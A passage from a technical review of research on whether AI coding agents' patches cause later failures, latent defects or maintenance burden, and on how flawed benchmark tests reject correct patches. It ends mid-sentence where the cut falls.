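Like Version A, some agent code passes its tests but breaks when somebody makes a reasonable edit elsewhere. In one SWE-Maintain episode, an agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a library that reads schedules, work with Python 3, which had dropped the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes from the project's history then added code that relied on the replacement, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version with an undefined-name error.

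But there were only 36 such cases among the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, compared with 53 in which the agent's own history was the better start. Agents tended to benefit when their earlier change had modified functions that the next task needed. The evidence suggests that keeping earlier tests passing removes most of the disadvantage of building on agents' code. Some models may still score a few points lower, particularly when the next task changes the same functions.

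### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would use code that no model has seen, so researchers could take tasks from private or very recent repositories. They would give the same written request for each task to agents and to developers who don't know the project. Every solution would have to pass the same tests, strengthened with mutants so that bugs the tests would otherwise miss aren't mistaken for code that is hard to edit. An agent would then build on each solution, making several separate attempts at a follow-up task that changes the same functions.

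The new human solutions are the most important part. In CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, the human code is the project's original, and the developers wrote their later tests for it. Any other version may fail those tests just because it is different. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched function signatures. If a second developer's code caused as many later failures as an agent's, the problem would be departing from the original rather than agent authorship.

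The experiment would also need about 3,000 pairs, five times as many as in the last row of SWE-Maintain's table, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points. This estimate assumes that agents would get different results from the two starting points about as often as they did in CodeThread (18% of pairs) and SWE-Maintain (14% of test-passing pairs).

### Longer sequences of changes

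Other benchmarks show how much performance can fall when an agent keeps working on its own code, though the reasons for the drop are less clear. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the developers' earlier fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context.

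The gap grew with each bug in the chain. GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from the developers' code each time, so the later bugs were not harder. Starting from its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. Letting an agent keep its notes and conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference to the average.

To see how many of these failures came from the chain, Jin and colleagues looked at second and third bugs that agents had failed to fix when starting from their own code. In 48% of these cases, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from the developers' code. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little in an earlier fix. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' first fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two mentioned in the issue.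 A test for a later bug then failed even though the agent had made the right change for that bug.

The researchers didn't separate chains whose first fix passed its tests from those whose first fix failed. The 22-point gap therefore combines inherited failures with any code debt. SWE-Maintain's results suggest that most of the gap comes from inherited failures.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 longer tasks, which cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits of a project's history. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes requirements, then a second agent edits the code. Most of the 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. But the agents were told not to run any tests, so these rates are weak evidence of how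 often an agent would break tests if it could check its work before handing it over.

Package upgrades are also difficult for agents. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents had to keep upgrading their own code through 12 series of releases, and nine combinations of model and tool averaged a resolve rate of 44.8%.

### Messy code and the next change

All of these benchmarks start from a project that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent sees only the current request and its existing code, with no instructions on how to organise the program.

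GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem. A checkpoint's tests include those from earlier checkpoints, so one uncorrected mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the current checkpoint's tests were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of explicitly requested features were counted. It is hard to say how bad 14.8% is without results from people on the same problems.

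Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. Each function receives a mass:

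mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a 25-line function with a complexity of 12 has a mass of 12 × 5 = 60. Ten 4-line functions, each with a complexity of 3, have a combined mass of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Agents' programs averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the repositories. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pieces of code.

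The comparison with people is rough. The agents were writing small programs from scratch, under instructions that asked only for a working solution, while the human repositories had grown over many commits. The researchers also based the list of wasteful patterns partly on verbose code they had seen, so the list may fit agents' habits better than people's. Prompting agents to avoid such habits made their code much less verbose and eroded, but the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and the agents passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

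Messy code was not much more likely to fail at the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.018) and a weak positive correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167). The total number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

Static metrics did no better in two other papers. CodeThread found that complexity and size didn't explain why agents failed when they built on rewritten functions. SWE-Maintain tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and none predicted when code that passed its tests would hinder the next task. However, its 36 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

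The metrics can also disagree. In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues compared agents' solutions with the developers' on tasks the agents had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines complexity with other measures. The researchers conclude that agents' code is tidy on the surface but harder to maintain. However, their comparison doesn't test whether anyone found the code harder to edit.

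A team therefore shouldn't expect a complexity score to predict whether an agent's next change will work. The scores may still help control costs, since a model has to read more text in a larger program. They may also help a team find code that a person would struggle with, even if an agent handles it easily.

### When people make the next edit

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories for at least six months. People made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files.

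In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files, although the difference narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the human files. This is mildly reassuring, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may barely be used. Agents may also have received easier or less important work.

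A controlled trial avoids these problems. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

The researchers found no significant difference in the second group's completion times or code quality. Their analysis suggested that any benefit from the first developer's use of AI was small at most, and very uncertain. This is the most direct evidence available on human editors, and it shows no sign that AI-assisted code is harder for them to extend.

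The trial took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat, so a developer decided what went into each solution. An agent may write a whole patch that nobody reads closely. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code in CodeThread but decided against it because they would have needed too many developers. Repeating Borg's second phase with patches written entirely by current agents would test whether people find such code harder to build on.

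### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Two patches written in parallel can also break each other. Suppose the shop's program uses Version C, and two agents start work from the same copy. One removes the caller's sort so that the newest orders appear first. It adds a test that checks that orders with the ids [7, 9, 7] produce no repeats, and the test passes. The other agent sees that the caller in its copy sorts the orders, so it replaces Version C with Version A to save memory. All of its tests pass too.

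The patches edit different files, so the version-control system combines them without reporting a conflict. The program now has an unsorted list and a function that needs a sorted one. Each patch was correct for the code its author was working from, and a reviewer who read them separately could reasonably have approved both.

CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and the other benchmarks in this section apply changes one after another, so an agent can always see the earlier changes before it starts. Their results don't measure how often patches written in parallel break each other. This problem is likely to grow as more agents work on a repository at once, because the number of pairs of patches rises faster than the number of patches. Going from ten open patches to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

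Testing every pair would take a lot of computing time, but a team can run the full test suite on the combined code just before each merge. GitHub's merge queue does this automatically by testing each pull request together with the ones ahead of it. In the shop's case, the first agent's new test would fail once the second patch was added. If the first agent hadn't written that test, the combined code would pass, because the shop's original test calls the function directly with [7, 7, 9].

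## Defects that surface months after the change is accepted

If the shop's combined code passes its tests, both patches go into use, and the repeated orders may go unnoticed until a customer receives two parcels. A developer then repairs the function, perhaps months after a maintainer accepted the patch that made it fragile.

Researchers can trace a repair back through a repository's history to the change that made it necessary, then give an agent the original task and see whether it avoids the defect the developers missed. They can also count how often changes by agents and by people later needed fixing. The results seem to conflict. Agents usually repeat the developers' mistakes when given the old tasks, but in real projects their changes don't clearly cause more bugs than people's.

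### Tracing a fix to its cause

The usual method is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works on commits, the individual sets of edits in a repository's history:

1. It finds a commit that fixes a bug, using a linked bug report or words such as "fix" or "crash" in the commit's message.
2. It lists the lines that the fix deleted or rewrote.
3. For each of those lines, it looks up the last commit that changed the line before the fix. The version-control system Git has a command for this called `git blame`.
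4. It names those commits as the source of the bug. Some versions first rule out commits that developers made after someone had reported the bug.

Suppose Version A of the shop's function contains this line, which keeps an order if its id differs from that of the last order kept:

```python
if not kept or order.id != kept[-1].id:
```

A developer fixes the bug by comparing each order with all the orders kept so far:

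```python
if all(order.id != k.id for k in kept):
```

SZZ traces the old line to the commit that introduced Version A. It misses the patch that removed the caller's sort, although both changes were necessary for the failure. If the developer had restored the sort instead, SZZ would not have examined Version A's code.

Other ordinary events can cause SZZ to fail. If someone had renamed `kept` to `result` before the fix, the renaming would be the last change to the line, and SZZ would wrongly identify it as the source of the bug. If the developer had fixed the bug only by adding new lines, SZZ would have no old line to trace and would identify no commit. It can also attribute an extrinsic bug, which no recorded change caused, to a commit.

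Patel and colleagues measured these errors on 376 bugs for which a maintainer had named the responsible pull request. SZZ identified the right pull request for 172 bugs (46%), the wrong one for 90, and none for 114. Two language models then screened these matches and removed 77 of the 90 wrong ones and 18 of the 172 right ones. Of the 167 matches that remained, 13 (8%) were wrong.

Without such screening, the results are much less reliable. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the version in PyDriller, a tool for analysing repositories. They cite a test by Rosa and colleagues in which this version found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced one. At those rates, it would find 67 of every 100 bug-introducing commits and wrongly flag about 105 others.

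Errors this large can hide a real difference. Suppose that agents and people each contribute 1,000 changes, and that 100 of the agents' changes and 150 of the people's introduce a bug. At those error rates, SZZ would correctly flag 67 of the agents' changes and about 100 of the people's, and would also flag about 262 harmless changes. If these false positives were split evenly between the groups, SZZ would flag about 198 of the agents' changes and 232 of the people's in total. The people's bug rate would then appear only 17% higher than the agents', when it is actually 50% higher.

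### Foresight-SWE: replaying changes that went wrong

Foresight-SWE, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues that appeared in November 2026, contains 212 pairs from 35 popular repositories, each consisting of an original pull request and its later fix.

One pair comes from pytest, a testing tool that skips virtual environments, which are folders of installed packages, when it searches a project for tests. A contributor changed pytest to recognise these folders by a marker file that Python's standard tool creates. The change passed review and a maintainer merged it. But environments created by conda, a widely used package manager, didn't contain that file, so pytest began to pick up tests from installed packages. By day 23, users had reported substantial breakage, and a conda maintainer had joined the discussion. The fix followed on day 25.

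Conda environments already existed when the contributor wrote the change, so somebody could have tested the change with one on the first day. For every pair, Patel and colleagues required the tests from the later fix to fail on the code as it stood immediately after the original pull request, which shows that the defect was already there. They began with 11,609 candidate pairs, more than 90% of them found with SZZ, and 492 remained after all the checks. The 212 pairs in the benchmark are a sample of those.

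The median gap between the original pull request and the fix is 88 days, and the longest is more than three years. Most of that time probably passes before anyone reports the problem. In Django, for comparison, the median fixed bug took only 5.3 days from report to repair. In 129 of the 212 cases, the program gives a wrong result without raising an error, which makes the defect easy to miss. The defects are usually easy to repair, however. The median fix changes 15 lines, compared with 99 for the original pull request, and a language model estimated that 125 of the fixes would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

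An agent receives the repository as it was before the original pull request, along with a description of the task that doesn't mention the defect. The researchers then run the tests from both pull requests on its patch. To count towards the foresight resolve rate, the patch must pass all of these:

- the original pull request's fail-to-pass tests
- its pass-to-pass tests
- the later fix's fail-to-pass tests

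On average, eleven models resolved the original task in 60.7% of cases but had a foresight resolve rate of 14.8%. Five of the models also attempted the later fix as a separate task, with a description of the defect.

| Model | Original task resolved | Foresight resolve rate | Defect fixed when described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 94.8% |
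| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% | 85.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate of the eleven models. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 6.1%, largely because it resolved only 18.4% of the original tasks. A low score can therefore mean that an agent couldn't complete the original task, rather than that it failed to anticipate the later defect. Across all models, about a quarter of the patches that resolved the original task also avoided the later defect.

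Once they had a description of the defects, the five models in the table fixed 91.2% of them on average. The comparison with the original task is imperfect, because here the models started from the developers' code and had only the fix to make, which was usually much smaller than the original task. But even among these models' successful patches for the original task, only about 27% avoided the defect. The size of this gap supports Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty is recognising the problem.

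In one task, all eleven models missed a defect that a single line of code could have prevented. A library built classes from lists of fields. It checked the order of the fields before passing them to a function supplied by the user, and the task was to move the check after the function. Users' functions often returned a generator, a Python object that can be read only once. After the change, the library read the result twice and got no values the second time. The fix stored the values in a tuple, which can be read repeatedly.

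The models' average foresight resolve rate fell from 18.3% for defects rated easy to fix to 2.1% for those rated hard, while the share of original tasks they resolved changed much less. They also avoided defects that silently produced a wrong result less often (12.5%) than defects that raised an error (18.5%).

### Asking the agent to look ahead

Patel and colleagues tried two ways to improve the agent's foresight. One was a longer prompt, in which they told the agent to look for edge cases before, during and after writing the patch. They suggested that it read how other code calls the functions involved and consider inputs the description doesn't mention, while staying within the scope of the task. The other was self-review, in which the agent checked its finished patch with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex and repaired any problems it found.

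In each cell below, the left-hand figure is the share of original tasks resolved and the right-hand figure is the foresight resolve rate.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.4% / 18.4% | 77.8% / 24.5% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| Prompt about edge cases | 82.5% / 31.6% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| Self-review | 69.8% / 24.1% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
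| Both | 70.3% / 32.5% | 64.6% / 35.8% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

In the paper's detailed results, self-review raised the foresight resolve rate for all three models, though Sonnet's increase was only three tasks and could easily be chance. For Claude Opus 5, self-review added 11.3 points and the prompt added 8.0. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which attributes the 11.3-point gain to prompting and states that review tools don't help.

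Every method also reduced the number of original tasks resolved. GPT-5.6 Sol with the longer prompt had the best trade-off, gaining 28 tasks on the foresight measure and resolving 4 fewer original tasks. With self-review, the same model gained 12 tasks on the foresight measure and resolved 31 fewer original tasks. The longer prompt made Sonnet worse on both measures, with 7 fewer successes on the foresight measure and 32 fewer original tasks resolved.

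A task from aiohttp, a Python networking library, shows that an agent can avoid a defect developers found only later and still fail. The original pull request stopped cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early, but it blurred the difference between releasing a connection and closing it, which a later fix restored. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake. With the longer prompt, it avoided the mistake but also tidied up other code and failed the original tests.

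These losses matter less than they seem to if a team has tests for the requested behaviour. The team would see the failure at once and could go back to the earlier patch, whereas the latent defect might stay hidden for months. A team without such tests could end up with a worse patch and not know it.

### What a low foresight score can't show

The human developers' foresight resolve rate on these tasks would be zero, because Patel and colleagues selected only changes in which both the original author and the reviewers had missed the defect. Claude Opus 5's rate of 24.5% therefore doesn't show whether it is better or worse than human developers. A fair comparison would need other developers to attempt the same tasks without knowing about the defect, and nobody has run one.

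The benchmark also checks for only one defect per task. An agent may avoid that defect only because it happened to choose a different design, and may introduce another that the tests don't cover. Unnecessary defensive code doesn't lower the score, and an instruction to search for edge cases encourages it. Patel and colleagues don't report how much of this code resulted from the prompts.

Memorisation could bias the results in either direction. A model that had memorised the later fix would have an advantage. One that had memorised only the original pull request might reproduce its defect, and so appear to have less foresight than it would show on unfamiliar code. Both are possible because the pairs date from 2021 to 2026 and come from well-known projects.

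Some pairs may also be mismatched. A co-author who had not helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of the pairs and agreed in 90.9% of cases that the later pull request fixed a bug from the earlier one. The other 9.1% were debatable, which is too few to explain the low scores.

### Reverts and bug fixes in real projects

Foresight-SWE doesn't compare AI-written changes with people's, but project histories make that comparison possible. The simplest measure is how often developers revert, or undo, a commit. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an index of more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents and compared the revert rates for three agents with those for people's commits in the same projects.

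| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people often use it in new projects, where they try things out and discard them. Of 28 sampled projects that used OpenHands, 19 had adopted it within 30 days of starting.

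A revert rate also doesn't show how many reverts there are. If a team doubled its output with agents and the share reverted stayed the same, its developers would still have about twice as many reverts to deal with.

Revert rates probably miss most latent defects. By the time a defect appears, other code may depend on the change, so a developer is more likely to fix the defect than to revert the change. Developers also revert changes for reasons other than bugs, such as a change of plan.

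Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also used SZZ to count the changes that developers repaired, comparing 2,275 merged pull requests from five agents with 2,275 from people, taken from the same Python repositories and periods. They split each repository's period of agent activity into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still negligible. One significant result in four comparisons is weak evidence that agents did better. The small differences are also weak evidence that agents and people perform alike, because SZZ often identifies the wrong commit.

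Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher form of SZZ on their much larger collection. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. This happened between a third and just over half as often as expected from the agents' share of all commits. They consider this their weakest evidence because the index was missing 15% to 46% of recent commits and the previous commit they found was often not the real one. The measure also leaves out fixes made by agents, so if developers use Claude Code to fix its own mistakes, those mistakes aren't counted.

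### Problems that stay and code that keeps changing

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for problems directly in the code instead of waiting for someone to fix them. They collected 302,579 commits labeled with one of five AI tools and ran static analysis, which checks code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The researchers then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the repository.

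Of the 464,900 problems that could be followed, 22.7% were still in the code. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This may mean that developers remove most problems early or not at all, although each age group comes from different commits. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted the file for an unrelated reason.

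We can learn little about latent defects from these figures. In 89.3% of cases the problem was a code smell, a pattern such as an unused variable that makes code harder to maintain but doesn't make it wrong. Only about 0.5% of the commits introduced what the researchers call a correctness issue. Static analysis would not flag Version A, because the code is valid and the fault is an assumption about the list. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare these commits with human ones, because they doubted that they could identify a set of purely human commits.

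A few of the correctness issues were real defects that caused trouble later. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting text from websites, an agent called Devin wrote a function call that used an undefined variable, `cache`. The program stopped with an error whenever it reached that line, and the mistake remained for 42 days. A static analysis tool could have reported it before the merge.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of longer-term problems in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They identified AI-written code by looking for comments in which developers credited a tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and compared each commit containing it with an earlier one by a person in the same repository.

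In the first seven days, the two groups needed similar amounts of further editing. After 30 and 90 days, developers had returned to the AI-assisted code more often and changed more of it. They were also slightly more likely to have made a fix, and the code took longer to stop changing. The AI-assisted commits were smaller, so their size doesn't explain the extra work. Most of the extra work came from a minority of commits that developers edited repeatedly.

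But the choice of human commits may explain part of this result. Mao and colleagues took them from before the project's first known use of AI, to avoid unlabelled AI code, and only from periods when the project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly. They did not limit the AI-assisted commits to such periods. If some of those came from periods of rapid growth, developers would have edited the surrounding code more often regardless of who wrote it. The result also may not hold for agents that edit a repository themselves, because most of the AI-written code came from ChatGPT, whose answers developers typically copy into a file.

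### What could distort the comparison

Agents may get easier work than humans. In the pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined, agents worked mainly on documentation, dependencies and tests, and a change to documentation is very unlikely to introduce a bug in the program. They matched the human pull requests to the agents' ones by repository and period but not by type of task, so the comparison probably favours the agents.

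The mix of tasks also depends on whether researchers sample pull requests or direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests whose titles stated a type of change, but 21% of its labelled direct commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of those commits. A defect rate measured in one sample may therefore not apply to the other, even for the same agent.

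Review also affects the results. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of people's. The merged pull requests from agents had received 2.2 comments on average, compared with 1.5 for those from people. If reviewers turn down more of the agents' work and discuss the rest more, they probably catch some defects before the merge, so the field records reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agents'.

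Recent changes have also had little time to fail. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, only six months after the launch of Codex, which had written most of the agents' merged pull requests. The median defect in Foresight-SWE took 88 days to reach a fix, so many defects in those pull requests had probably not been found yet. The human pull requests were equally recent, so this doesn't bias the comparison unless agents' defects take longer to appear, as Mao and colleagues' results might suggest. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents' rate fell over time because reviewers gained experience or the agents improved, but it could also have fallen because there was less time to find bugs in later pull requests.

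Finally, some of the "human" code is probably AI-written. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code's account name, they found only 3.3% of the commits they could identify by combining several methods. Even the combined methods miss commits that never had a label or whose developers removed it. AI code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever group's code is better.

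The direction of the overall error is therefore uncertain. Easier tasks and stricter review make agents look better than they would on equal terms, while unlabelled code and SZZ errors shrink any measured difference. The records rule out a very large increase in reverts for the agents and projects they cover, but a moderate increase in latent defects could go unnoticed.

### How agents can have little foresight and ordinary bug rates

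Foresight-SWE contains only changes that went wrong, while the field records cover all kinds of changes. Suppose people write 1,000 changes, and 100 of them contain a latent defect. A benchmark like Foresight-SWE would use only those 100. An agent that completed all 100 tasks and avoided the known defect in 25 of them would repeat it in the other 75.

Its total over all 1,000 tasks also depends on the 900 where people made no mistake. If x is the share of those 900 in which the agent introduces a defect of its own, and it adds no new defects to the other 100 tasks, then

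agent's defective changes = 75 + 900x

If x is 1%, the agent produces 84 defective changes, compared with 100 from people. If x is 2.8%, it produces about 100, and if x is 10%, it produces 165. Its benchmark score would be the same in all three cases because the benchmark doesn't measure x.

A second group of developers might make many of the same mistakes as the first and still have an ordinary overall bug rate. If they avoided only a quarter of the defects, as the agents did, the agents' foresight would be normal for the profession. If they avoided three quarters, the agents' foresight would be poor, and the agents would need to be unusually reliable elsewhere, or get more help from reviewers, to match the developers' overall bug rate.

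An agent works alone in the benchmark and nobody reads its patch, but in most of the projects behind the field records, a maintainer decided what to merge. A team that starts merging agents' patches without reading them can't assume that its bug rate will stay at the level found in those records.

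## False alarms, and the cost of checking every change

Reading every patch takes time, so a team whose agents produce dozens a day may add stricter automatic checks instead. Yu and colleagues, for example, wrote stronger tests that rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. But strict checks also reject some correct patches. The team may then discard a working fix or spend time repairing code that had nothing wrong with it.

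### How a correct patch fails a check

Some tests pass only if the code includes a particular implementation detail. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make pylint, a code-checking tool, show Python's type hints in the diagrams it draws. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it. The issue never mentions that function. If a patch produces the right diagrams without it, the tests still fail with an import error before any of them runs.

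Other tests check requirements that the task description leaves out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A check can also enforce behavior that nobody will want, for example by failing any patch that keeps both `ab12` and `AB12` when the shop means them to be different orders. This mistake is especially likely in checks for latent defects because they test for conditions that haven't arisen yet.

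### OpenAI's two audits

The pylint and SymPy examples come from the audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the audit covered 138 that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

Auditors examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or issue text of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour the issue didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but nobody audited the other 362 tasks in the same way.

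Unfair tests also help models that have seen the solution. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added the parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed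 some broken ones.

These totals include tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, but also tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound, even by the lower count of flawed tasks. At least 56 of the tasks that the best model passed were therefore among the 200 broken ones, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

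### Looking for both kinds of error

An audit that looks only for unfair tests can make a benchmark easier to pass without making it more accurate. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, criticises the original screening of SWE-bench Verified for this reason, and measures both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted repairs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did the same for 17,861 tasks used to train coding agents. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward if its patch passes the tests. Every task already had working fail-to-pass tests. An agent then wrote two sorts of patch for each task and ran the tests on them:

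- Plausible but wrong patches, such as a fix that handles only the reported example. If one passed, the tests were too loose.
- Correct patches that differed from the developers' solution. If one failed, the tests were too strict.

The agent judged the tests too loose in 30.0% of tasks and too strict in 17.6%. One of the strict tests came from WALinuxAgent, a program that manages Linux machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The issue was that the help text left out an option for showing the configuration. The agent's patch added the option to the printed text, and the agent confirmed that it appeared. But the only fail-to-pass test required the function that prints the help text to return it too, as the developers' version does, so the correct patch received no reward.

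For 1,233 tasks, Liu and colleagues added a requirement to the issue because a test checked for it and users would reasonably want it. They discarded tasks like the WALinuxAgent one, where adding the missing requirement would have turned a request to fix a bug into a request to copy the developers' code.

Both percentages depend on the agent's judgement of which patches were correct. The agent may also have missed a patch that would have exposed a bad test. Each task received only one verdict, even if its tests had both faults.

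*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found many more overly strict tests in SWE-Gym, another collection of training tasks. Two models from different companies examined each assertion, the line in a test that states an expected result. If either flagged an assertion as possibly unfair, agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch on that point. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a patch that the model that wrote it judged reasonable. By this measure, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that would reject a correct fix. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts, and agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the repository settled the disputed point.

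Unfair tests were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had an unfair test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding the missing requirement to a task's issue raised the model's successes by an average of 2.1 out of eight, and on one task a single added sentence raised them from zero to seven.

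Researchers can easily blame the model for a fault in the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which coding agents revived old software, reports 28 defects in the project's checks. Of these, 24 made the checks reject valid work and 2 made them accept faulty work. The researchers had initially blamed the model in all but one case. They now check the benchmark whenever several separately written programs give the same answer but it differs from the expected one.

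### How well agents' own tests judge patches

Agents also write tests to decide whether a patch is ready. *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how well those tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. It has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents, of which 27,749 passed the official tests and 54,830 failed. An agent writes tests for each issue, and the researchers run them on the original code, the reference patch and all the other patches for that task.

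The researchers call a set of tests fully valid if it fails on the original code, passes with the reference patch, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its tests were fully valid on only 9.21% of tasks. The standard is demanding because the average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and a single mistake counts as failure.

The averages for individual patches are more useful to a team choosing a check.

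| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests was for a bug that stopped the Caddy web server from starting when its configuration listed several default addresses. The test also required an error if the list was empty, which the issue didn't ask for, so it rejected a correct patch. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so it accepted a patch labelled as incorrect. The issue didn't mention the order either, so accepting that patch may not have been a mistake, and the fault may be in the official tests.

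The consequences depend on how many patches are wrong to begin with. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 20 are wrong. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the tests would reject about 18 of the wrong patches and fail about 40 of the 80 correct ones. Roughly seven in ten rejections would be mistaken. In general, if p is the share of patches that are wrong, r the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, and a the share of correct patches that they accept, then

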